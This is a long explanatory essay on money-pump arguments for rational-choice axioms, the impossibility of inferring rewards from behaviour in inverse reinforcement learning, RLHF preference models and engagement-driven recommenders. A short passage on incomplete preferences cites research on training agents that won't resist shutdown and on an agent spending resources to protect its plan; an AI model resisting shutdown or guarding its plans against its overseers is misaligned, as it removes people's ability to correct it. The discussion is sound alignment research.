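A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to a person given her preferences, that leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson begins with an example set in 1955, in which a corrupt dean exploits a professor's preferences among three posts. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the better title is worth more to her than the extra money. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is now large. She starts with the offer of a full professorship. The dean lets her swap it for the assistant post, then that for the associate post, and then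 that for the full professorship, and he charges her $20 each time. She ends up with the offer she started with, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

This version fails if she knows which swaps she will be offered. She can foresee that she would accept the last one, so taking the associate post would leave her back in the full professorship, $60 poorer. She prefers to stop at the assistant post. She has then paid $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had, so she has not been exploited.

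Gustafsson closes this escape by changing the order. The dean makes up to three offers, and the talks end as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post. If she refused the associate post, she would therefore end up with the assistant post, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate post. If she refused to pay, she would then end up with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20. So she pays, although she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing every offer.

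Real deans rarely behave like this, but Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. A critic might reject that, or tell the professor to be resolute and refuse all three offers. But she would then have to turn down the assistant post while preferring it to what she has. Her cycle also causes trouble without a dean, because if all three contracts were available at once, she would prefer another to whichever she picked. The case against cycles is therefore strong, and most people would have to change little to avoid them, since clear evidence of cycles within one person's choices between gambles is scarce.

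Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Someone might be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but prefer three lumps to one. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so her preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle. Gustafsson's argument against her assumes that if she is indifferent between two cups, making one slightly worse will lead her to prefer the other. If it doesn't, he treats her as he would someone with a gap in her preferences. This part of the case for transitivity therefore depends on the case for completeness.

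### A money pump for a gap

A forced choice doesn't show that someone has a ranking, so defenders of completeness need to show that having a gap is a mistake.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar. Suppose she holds the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she accepts again. She now has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

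Unlike the professor, she could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force her to lose, but he argues that she should still refuse the first swap, in which she gives up the egg and a dollar for the album. If she made both swaps, she would end up with the egg she started with and be a dollar poorer, so one of them must be a mistake. It can't be the second, because by then the dollar is gone and she has no preference between the album and the egg. So the first swap is the mistake, even if she then keeps the album, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does later.

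This caution protects her from the simple pump but exposes her to a longer one. She now holds the egg and $2, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts:

| In exchange for the egg and $2 | If she refuses |
|---|---|
| The egg and $1 | He offers the egg alone |
| The egg alone | He offers the album and $1 |
| The album and $1 | He offers the album alone |
| The album alone | She keeps the egg and $2 |

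If he offers her the album alone, she might accept or refuse it. Refusing the album and $1 could therefore leave her with the album alone, which is worse, and could not lead to anything she prefers, so if she is cautious she accepts the album and $1. This means that if he offers her the egg alone, she is choosing between it and the album with $1, and might pick either. Refusing the egg and $1 at the start could then leave her with the egg alone, and again could not lead to anything she prefers. So she accepts the egg and $1, and gives up a dollar she could have kept by refusing every offer.

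### A rule that looks back

Thornley's answer is that agents should never take an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a woman who has traded the egg and a dollar for the album will refuse the egg alone. In the longer scheme, once she has turned down the album and $1, she will not take the album alone. She can safely refuse all four offers and keep the egg and $2.

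The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows which trades are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has turned down A, the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A, and her only alternative is C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Turning down A could only lead to something worse, so she would have taken A if she had looked ahead. The professor can't use the rule this way. After turning down the associate post, she would have to refuse the assistant post too, although she prefers it to the job she would be left with.

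Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses from the plans it now finds acceptable, picking any that was not previously worse than another of them. An agent that plans backwards with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof assumes only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this weaker condition.

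Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because they make choice depend on the past. Suppose two women with the same preferences are each choosing between the egg with $2 and the album alone. The first has just turned down the album with $1, while the second never had that offer. Under Thornley's rule, only the second woman may take the album. Yet the album with $1 is no longer available to either woman, so the earlier offer looks like a sunk cost, as when someone sits through a bad play because she has paid for the ticket.

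The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair, because the theatregoer acts against her present preference to leave, while the woman with the album has no preference for the rule to override. She needs some way to choose, and a rule that saves her money is better than tossing a coin. Gustafsson could accept that the rule is useful and still deny that rationality requires it. If rationality doesn't require it, she could ignore the rule and lose a dollar without making an irrational choice at any moment. He thinks this is impossible unless her preferences were irrational to begin with. Anyone who thinks that a series of choices can be a mistake even when no single choice is one will reject his conclusion, and the money pump alone doesn't settle who is right.

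Thornley asks instead whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences. For that question, whether a workable rule exists matters more than whether reason requires it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they won't resist shutdown. Petersen's look-back rule might fill in the missing preferences. In comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that an agent using the rule settles on one plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking an option once doesn't reveal a preference for it, because the same agent might pick the other if it faced the same choice again. Petersen is right about what a single choice reveals, but Wentworth's point matters if an agent would spend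 resources to protect its plan after settling on it.

Gaps in preferences also cause a problem that the rule doesn't solve. Suppose a woman would like to have one more apple and one more orange, but has no preference about trading a few of one fruit for a few of the other. A coin toss will either give her three apples and take away an orange, or give her three oranges and take away an apple. On average she gains one of each, which seems a good reason to accept. But she doesn't prefer either result to what she has now. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the principle that a gamble can't be better unless at least one of its possible results is better.

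### Consistency that nobody can compute

Gustafsson argues that even a limited mind can satisfy completeness. A person needs only a method for ranking two options when she compares them, just as a calculator has a method for adding any two numbers but doesn't store the sum of every pair.

Finding the best of many options can be hard. Suppose a household makes 60 yes-or-no decisions about what to buy, and the value of each purchase depends on the others. There are 2^60 combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Shortcuts exist for some utility functions, but computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for many others, based on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

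*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) combines the expected-utility axioms with the requirement that choices be computable in reasonable time. A person who meets both must behave as if she used some form of choice bracketing, splitting her decisions into groups and handling each group separately. For example, she might choose furniture without considering what she will spend on food. This works poorly if her purchases affect one another. Camara shows that she can be objectively better off using rough rules that would look irrational to an observer.

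This result weakens the case for having a model correct people's inconsistencies. Even if perfect consistency is ideal for someone with unlimited time, a person with limited time doesn't necessarily get closer to what she wants by becoming more consistent. The same goes for AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers of some objective, but calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical theory.

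### Utility functions that fit anything

A further objection is that the requirement to maximise expected utility rules out almost nothing by itself. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world, because an observer can assign 1 to the history that the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. By that standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is the professor who hands the dean $60, if her utility function rewards going round in a circle. Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that coherence therefore means little for agents in the real world, where no situation repeats exactly.

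Defenders can avoid this with Broome's limit on what counts as a different outcome, but that limit rests on judgements the axioms don't supply. Gustafsson needs such a limit too. Otherwise the professor could count "a full professorship after turning down the associate post" as a separate outcome with its own place in her ranking, and her preferences would no longer form a cycle.

The objection also affects predictions about AI. One common argument is that advanced systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, because they will avoid exploitation and only expected-utility maximisers can avoid it. Adam Bales argued in 2023 that this argument fails, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory is "only weakly informative" about how AI systems will behave. The theory becomes informative if we also assume that the utility function is simple, or that it concerns a few features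 of the world such as money or paperclips, but those assumptions need their own evidence.

### Which axioms survive?

The ban on cycles of strict preference has the best support. It holds for any single agent that has settled preferences and can foresee its choices, and Gustafsson's argument for it doesn't assume completeness. Thornley says that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms do assume completeness. That is true of his arguments for full transitivity and full independence, but not of his argument against Allais's choices.

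Independence is a reasonable policy for someone who makes many small bets, where good and bad luck tend to even out. Whether it should also govern a single large decision, such as whether to gamble a guaranteed million, remains open. The case for continuity is weaker. Gustafsson calls his own argument for it "almost a money-pump argument", because someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar never faces a sure loss. A trader can only charge her a fixed fee to remove a risk, which he can make as small as he likes. Completeness has the weakest case as a general requirement, since a person with gaps in her preferences can protect herself with a tie-breaking rule.

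None of these norms applies directly to a crowd of raters. Like the moody woman's choices, the crowd's majority choices can form a cycle even when every individual ranking is transitive.

Even where an axiom does hold, it doesn't determine which preference a person who violates it should change. The professor can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for the assistant post over the full professorship, the full professorship ranks first. Reversing one of the other two preferences puts the associate post first, and reversing the other puts the assistant post first. The axioms allow all three rankings, so a model that "corrects" her has to choose among them.

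## Can a reward function be recovered from behaviour?

A model that corrects people's mistakes has to identify which of their choices are mistakes. Behaviour alone isn't enough to do this, because people with different goals and different levels of competence can act identically. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this old observation for inverse reinforcement learning.

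### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair that produces it:

p(R) = π

Suppose a woman takes her umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. At least three pairs fit:

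| Planner | Reward for "umbrella if wet, none if dry" | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Follows the umbrella rule and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly. But an assistant that maximised the reward of 1 would hand her the umbrella on wet mornings, while one that avoided the reward of −1 would hide it.

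By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have on any reward function.

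### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a pair can produce the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But all three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be.

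A second argument applies even when planner p and reward function R correctly explain a person's behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, including the person's biases. Two minus signs hardly lengthen a program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from the exact opposite.

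Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and all their claims about simplicity depend on the programming language used to describe the pairs. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but only by already knowing that pair. Preferring programs that run quickly doesn't solve the problem either.

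### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Researchers have known since 2000 that several reward functions can fit one policy even when the planner is known. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes. One is multiplying every reward by a positive number. Another is moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The last is potential shaping, which works like a loan:

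R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ is the present value of one unit of reward that comes one step later. The person gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the bonus never affects which policy is better.

Some of the ambiguity does matter, because two reward functions can make the same action best in one environment and different actions best in another. An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the person in more environments. If the woman with the umbrella forgets it and will hire one for £3 but not for £5, an observer who assumes she is rational learns that staying dry is worth between £3 and £5 to her.

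Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown. Suppose the woman wants to get wet and lose money, but always picks the option she likes least. She would still hire an umbrella for £3 and refuse one for £5. Planner −p with reward −R produces the same behaviour as planner p with reward R in every environment, so each new observation fits both explanations equally well.

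### Do people judge results or decisions?

In practice, developers assume a planner, most often the Boltzmann model. Any error in this assumption can then distort the reward function they infer. An example comes from RLHF in its original setting, where people compare short clips of a robot or a game character. The usual partial-return model puts the rewards collected in each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula:

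P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rewards in A − rewards in B)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how well the character acted. Let V be the total reward that an ideal player could still collect from a given position. A clip's regret is the amount that its moves wasted. When every move has a predictable result:

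regret(A) = V(start) − (rewards in A + V(end))

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a car that loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal and each clip shows three moves. In one clip the car drives away from the goal and picks up a coin. In the other it drives towards the goal but doesn't reach it before the clip ends.

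| | Coin clip | Goal clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| V at the start | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| V at the end | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the coin clip, while the regret model predicts that over 99% will prefer the goal clip. If most people prefer the goal clip, a developer who assumes partial return has to infer different rewards to explain this, perhaps concluding that people dislike coins. More generally, such a developer would learn how each move compares with the best available one and treat that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake.

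Partial return also leaves out information that the developer needs. Adding 2 points to every move raises the total of both clips by 6, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the car now gains a point for every move, so its best policy is to avoid the goal and drive around forever. Comparing clips of equal length can never reveal the difference. The problem disappears if every game has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often fix it.

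Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models in 2022 on a delivery game. They taught players the rewards as dollar amounts, then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave a typical probability of about 57% to the clip people chose, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Reward functions learned from the comparisons under either model led to near-perfect driving with enough data, but the regret model more often achieved this with less.

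So regret described these people better, though only slightly, and in a single game whose rewards they had just learned. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good play, which is doubtful when a system is more skilled than its raters. For chatbots, the choice between the models has mattered less, because raters usually compare single complete answers, and over a single step the two models largely coincide. It should matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the opposite approach of training people to fit the model.)

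### How far can a small error spread?

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny bias in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to fall on the very actions that the observer happens to record.

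They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of choice

The constant *c* reflects how strongly choices respond to the reward. The result requires, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

Hong and colleagues then tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft, using data from 10 people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for expert pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred target shrank, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one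 number, the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward makes that distance large without changing how the reward function ranks policies, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but reward opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate's measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce an error of at least 0.5 on this measure, where the two reward functions are largely unrelated.

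Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. The inferred reward function might then include a bonus of 9,900 for entering a café and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. On entry, the penalty is discounted to 9,900, so the two cancel and the observer has no evidence against them. If the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is discounted to 9,800, and each visit seems to be worth 100. The error grows in proportion to the bonus and penalty.

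These results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including absurd ones like the café loan, while the spacecraft experiment allowed only different landing positions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates could avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward function remains a candidate. Any such restriction assumes something about what people value. Misjudging how randomly people choose is a common error when using the Boltzmann model, but it is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

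Newer work has made the assumptions more explicit without removing them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function learned from a slightly mistaken person carries over to new environments about as well as that person's own behaviour does. But it assumes that she acts well, with some random error, on a reward function close to her real one, which excludes large systematic biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that when the model of choice is wrong, the method still gives a well-defined reward function. That function may not be the person's own, and a developer may get no warning of the error.

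The error can also come from what the observer leaves out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect travellers' beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. A cyclist who avoids a bridge because she thinks it's closed will seem to dislike the bridge. People also change as they learn, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model people's errors assumed a fixed policy.

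### Learning the biases too

One reply is to learn people's biases from data along with their rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Noisy rationality can't explain this well, because the student's error is systematic. An observer that attributes her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

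Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows −p with −R, so they also had to assume either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows her reward function for some tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks might fix this, but the method would still need the assumptions.

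If the observer knows what kind of bias a person has, the bias can even help the observer infer what she values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a dangerous hole walks away from it whatever rewards lie beyond, so an observer learns little about which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one she values more.

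### Mistakes as sensible shortcuts

Resource rationality offers a more principled account of errors. It holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, and that many apparent mistakes are reasonable shortcuts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as adding a penalty for mental effort to the person's utility function. This limits the planners an observer has to consider, since each error should save some effort.

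Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied the idea to driving. In their model, a driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. The value of attending to a set of objects C is:

value of C = reward from driving as if only C existed − number of objects in C

A driver has good reason to notice a car in the overtaking lane, but not a parked car far from her route. What she notices also depends on habit, so if she learned to drive in southern California, she may ignore ice. If she then drives over an icy patch and risks sliding into a parked car, an observer who assumed that she noticed everything might infer that she doesn't much mind hitting parked cars.

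Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover the habits from their routes. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because parked cars matter so much that even drivers inclined to ignore them usually pay attention. The method took the rewards for driving as given, so the study shows that an observer can infer biases when the goals are known, which is easier than inferring both.

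Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality can supply the missing assumption. Explaining a bias as a good shortcut may mean appealing to the environments humans evolved in, which would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This objection is strongest against evolutionary versions, since a shortcut can also be sensible given a person's own goals and experience, as a driver's inattention to ice can be. But every version has to assume that people use their limited resources to get more of what they value, and the same behaviour would fit a planner that used its limited resources to get less of what it values.

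### Stating the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring values requires normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone can't establish these assumptions, just as, in David Hume's argument, facts alone don't imply what ought to be. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions.

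A poker game shows why these assumptions matter. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds them. Both explanations make her call rational given her beliefs, but in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites.

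An observer who could look inside Alice's head might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, but only after working out which brain activity represented which, and that takes interpretation too. If the observer asked her instead, her answer would also need interpreting, because it is behaviour too and a planner that lies could produce it. Treating her answer as sincere and well informed is a normative assumption, though usually a good one. Economists' rules for deciding which choices count rest on similar assumptions.

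Stating an assumption openly at least lets people dispute it, and they will not always agree. For example, an assistant that treated the caution of Buchak's chooser as an error would swap her certain million for Allais's gamble 2, while one that accepted Buchak's view would let her keep the million.

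## When a person's choices conflict, which show what they value?

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) argues that the option a person chooses, the option she prefers and the option that is best for her can differ even when she has made no mistake. Economists often assume the three are the same. If hearing about torture makes a woman ill and she campaigns against it, she acts partly to relieve her own distress, a motive Sen calls sympathy. If it doesn't upset her but she campaigns because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose something that leaves her worse off. Sen writes that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which welfare may be only one (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

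A utility function can represent the campaigner's choices, because the axioms don't require her to be selfish. But that function doesn't measure how well her life is going. Hausman accepts this. A preference in his all-things-considered sense includes her commitments, so satisfying it needn't benefit her. An assistant that maximised her welfare might cancel her donations, while one that satisfied her preferences would keep them.

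False beliefs can also lead people to choose against their preferences. In Hausman's example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

### Keeping what the choices agree on

Commitments and false beliefs complicate even a single choice. When choices conflict, an observer also has to decide which of them to count. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed to keep only the rankings that no choice contradicts. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of a list. Their rule is:

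x ranks above y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available

In a well-known example from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Suppose one customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, but never takes a stale bun if he can have either. Under the rule, cake and fruit both rank above the bun, and neither ranks above the other. The director can throw away the bun, but the rule doesn't settle whether she should put cake or fruit in front.

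The rule never produces a cycle if the planner knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. Suppose the professor in the money pump would take the full professorship if offered all three posts, but takes the assistant post when offered only that and the full professorship. Because these choices conflict, the rule leaves those two posts unranked and keeps her other two preferences. It could produce a cycle only if she rejected every post when offered all three.

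Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, whatever a person picks from a menu counts as one of the best options on it. They proved that no other rule with this property draws finer distinctions. But the rule gives little guidance when choices conflict often, so they let a planner first discard some choices, such as those a person made while confused. They admit that the planner can't always tell from the choices themselves which to discard. If someone plans to save money and then spends it, one observer may trust the plan because the saver made it away from temptation, while another may trust the later choice because the saver could then appreciate what she was giving up.

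The planner must also decide which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would survive if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever chooses it, but the fact that a woman is choosing for herself at midnight does not survive if a planner chooses for her. This test is more practical than asking which differences it is rational to care about, but it has odd results. Sen's polite guest would be rude to take the last apple, but not if her host handed it to her. Under the test, the host should therefore leave rudeness out of the description of the apple. The guest's choices then conflict, and the host learns nothing from them about whether she would like the apple.

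### Removing the mistakes

Preference purification treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) take the term from Hausman in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Thaler and Sunstein describe error-free choices as those a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

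To purify Joe's preferences, the director needs a model of how the display affects him. Suppose he would pay up to 30p extra to have cake instead of fruit when the cake is in front, and up to 10p extra to have fruit instead of cake when the fruit is in front. If being in front adds the same amount to the appeal of either food, then:

cake's real lead + effect of display = 30p

effect of display − cake's real lead = 10p

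Suppose Joe will pay 30p more for cake than for fruit when the cake is at the front of a display, but 10p more for fruit when the fruit is at the front. If being in front adds the same amount to either food, that amount is 20p, and Joe really prefers cake by 10p. But perhaps only cake benefits from being in front, because seeing it up close sets off a craving. Then his choice with the fruit in front is undistorted, so he really prefers fruit by 10p, and the craving adds 40p to the cake. Both models fit everything he does. More generally, behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person's goals are and what errors they make in pursuing them.

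Researchers have proposed purification for more serious decisions. Infante and colleagues describe a method that Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors published in 2001. In it, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the weighting of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. This serves the patient well only if the weights were errors rather than the kind of caution Buchak defends.

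Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, which faulty psychology keeps them from acting on. They imagine Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but his own tastes. He would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts might not settle which is better, and he would still feel drawn to whichever was in front. Following that inclination wouldn't be an error in reasoning. If rationality did require a complete ranking, he could fill the gap arbitrarily, but the director couldn't discover how he would fill it, and the result would hardly be a preference that the real Joe already had.

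The objection is strong when someone may have a preferential gap or when people construct their preferences as they answer, but it is weaker when there is an independent standard of success. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. But in an experiment they describe, students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while others choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12, and there is no similar standard for deciding which valuation is mistaken.

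In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification without an inner agent. Beck bases it on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but structural rationality alone doesn't determine which consistent ranking to use, and at least two are available for Joe.

### Opportunity, and the case for modest models

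In work that began in 2004, Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of looking for Joe's real preference. In his view, Joe has an interest in being able to get whatever he turns out to want and is willing to pay for, even if his wants are inconsistent. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit therefore serves him better than one that sells only fruit.

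Larger menus don't always help people choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Sugden can reply that the jam was still there to take. A more serious limitation is that comparing opportunities can't settle how to order the options, since the cafeteria gives Joe the same two opportunities whichever food is in front. Someone also has to choose the order on a website with millions of items, where it determines most of what people see.

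Defenders of revealed preference avoid many of these problems by claiming less for the model. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic theory is about choices, so evidence about the mental processes behind them can't refute it. They also argued that economists are not therapists whose task is to make people happier. Thoma responds to the objection about beliefs by granting that an economist must know something about Romeo's mind to describe the options as he saw them, but argues that "preference" can still mean a pattern in his choices among those options.

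This defence covers using a model to predict people's choices, but not using it to decide what to offer them. Gul and Pesendorfer's separation of the two tasks is hard to maintain in a recommender system, which predicts which posts or videos each user will click on and uses those predictions to decide what to show them.

### Crisps, salad and social media

The predictions usually concern engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that maximises engagement to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them. The guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest kept eating salad instead, the host would probably be right to infer that they wanted more.

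Their model gives each user a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, the impulsive self may keep her watching anyway, with probability *p* after each item. On average:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

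net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self never opens the app. Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1:

| Content | Items watched with interest | Items watched on impulse | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
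| Harder still | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that sees only the totals can't distinguish the second row from the third, although the user gains from one change and loses from the other. If the platform keeps making content harder to stop watching, engagement rises until the user gets nothing from her visits and suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to benefit its users but misreads their behaviour. They don't treat all impulsive viewing as harmful, because engagement and benefit can rise together for a while if the content that is harder to stop watching is also more enjoyable.

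The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. That is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is a normative assumption. Infante and colleagues would ask why slow thinking should always produce a consistent ranking. Field experiments can at least show whether what people say they want differs from what they engage with.

### Asking users what they want

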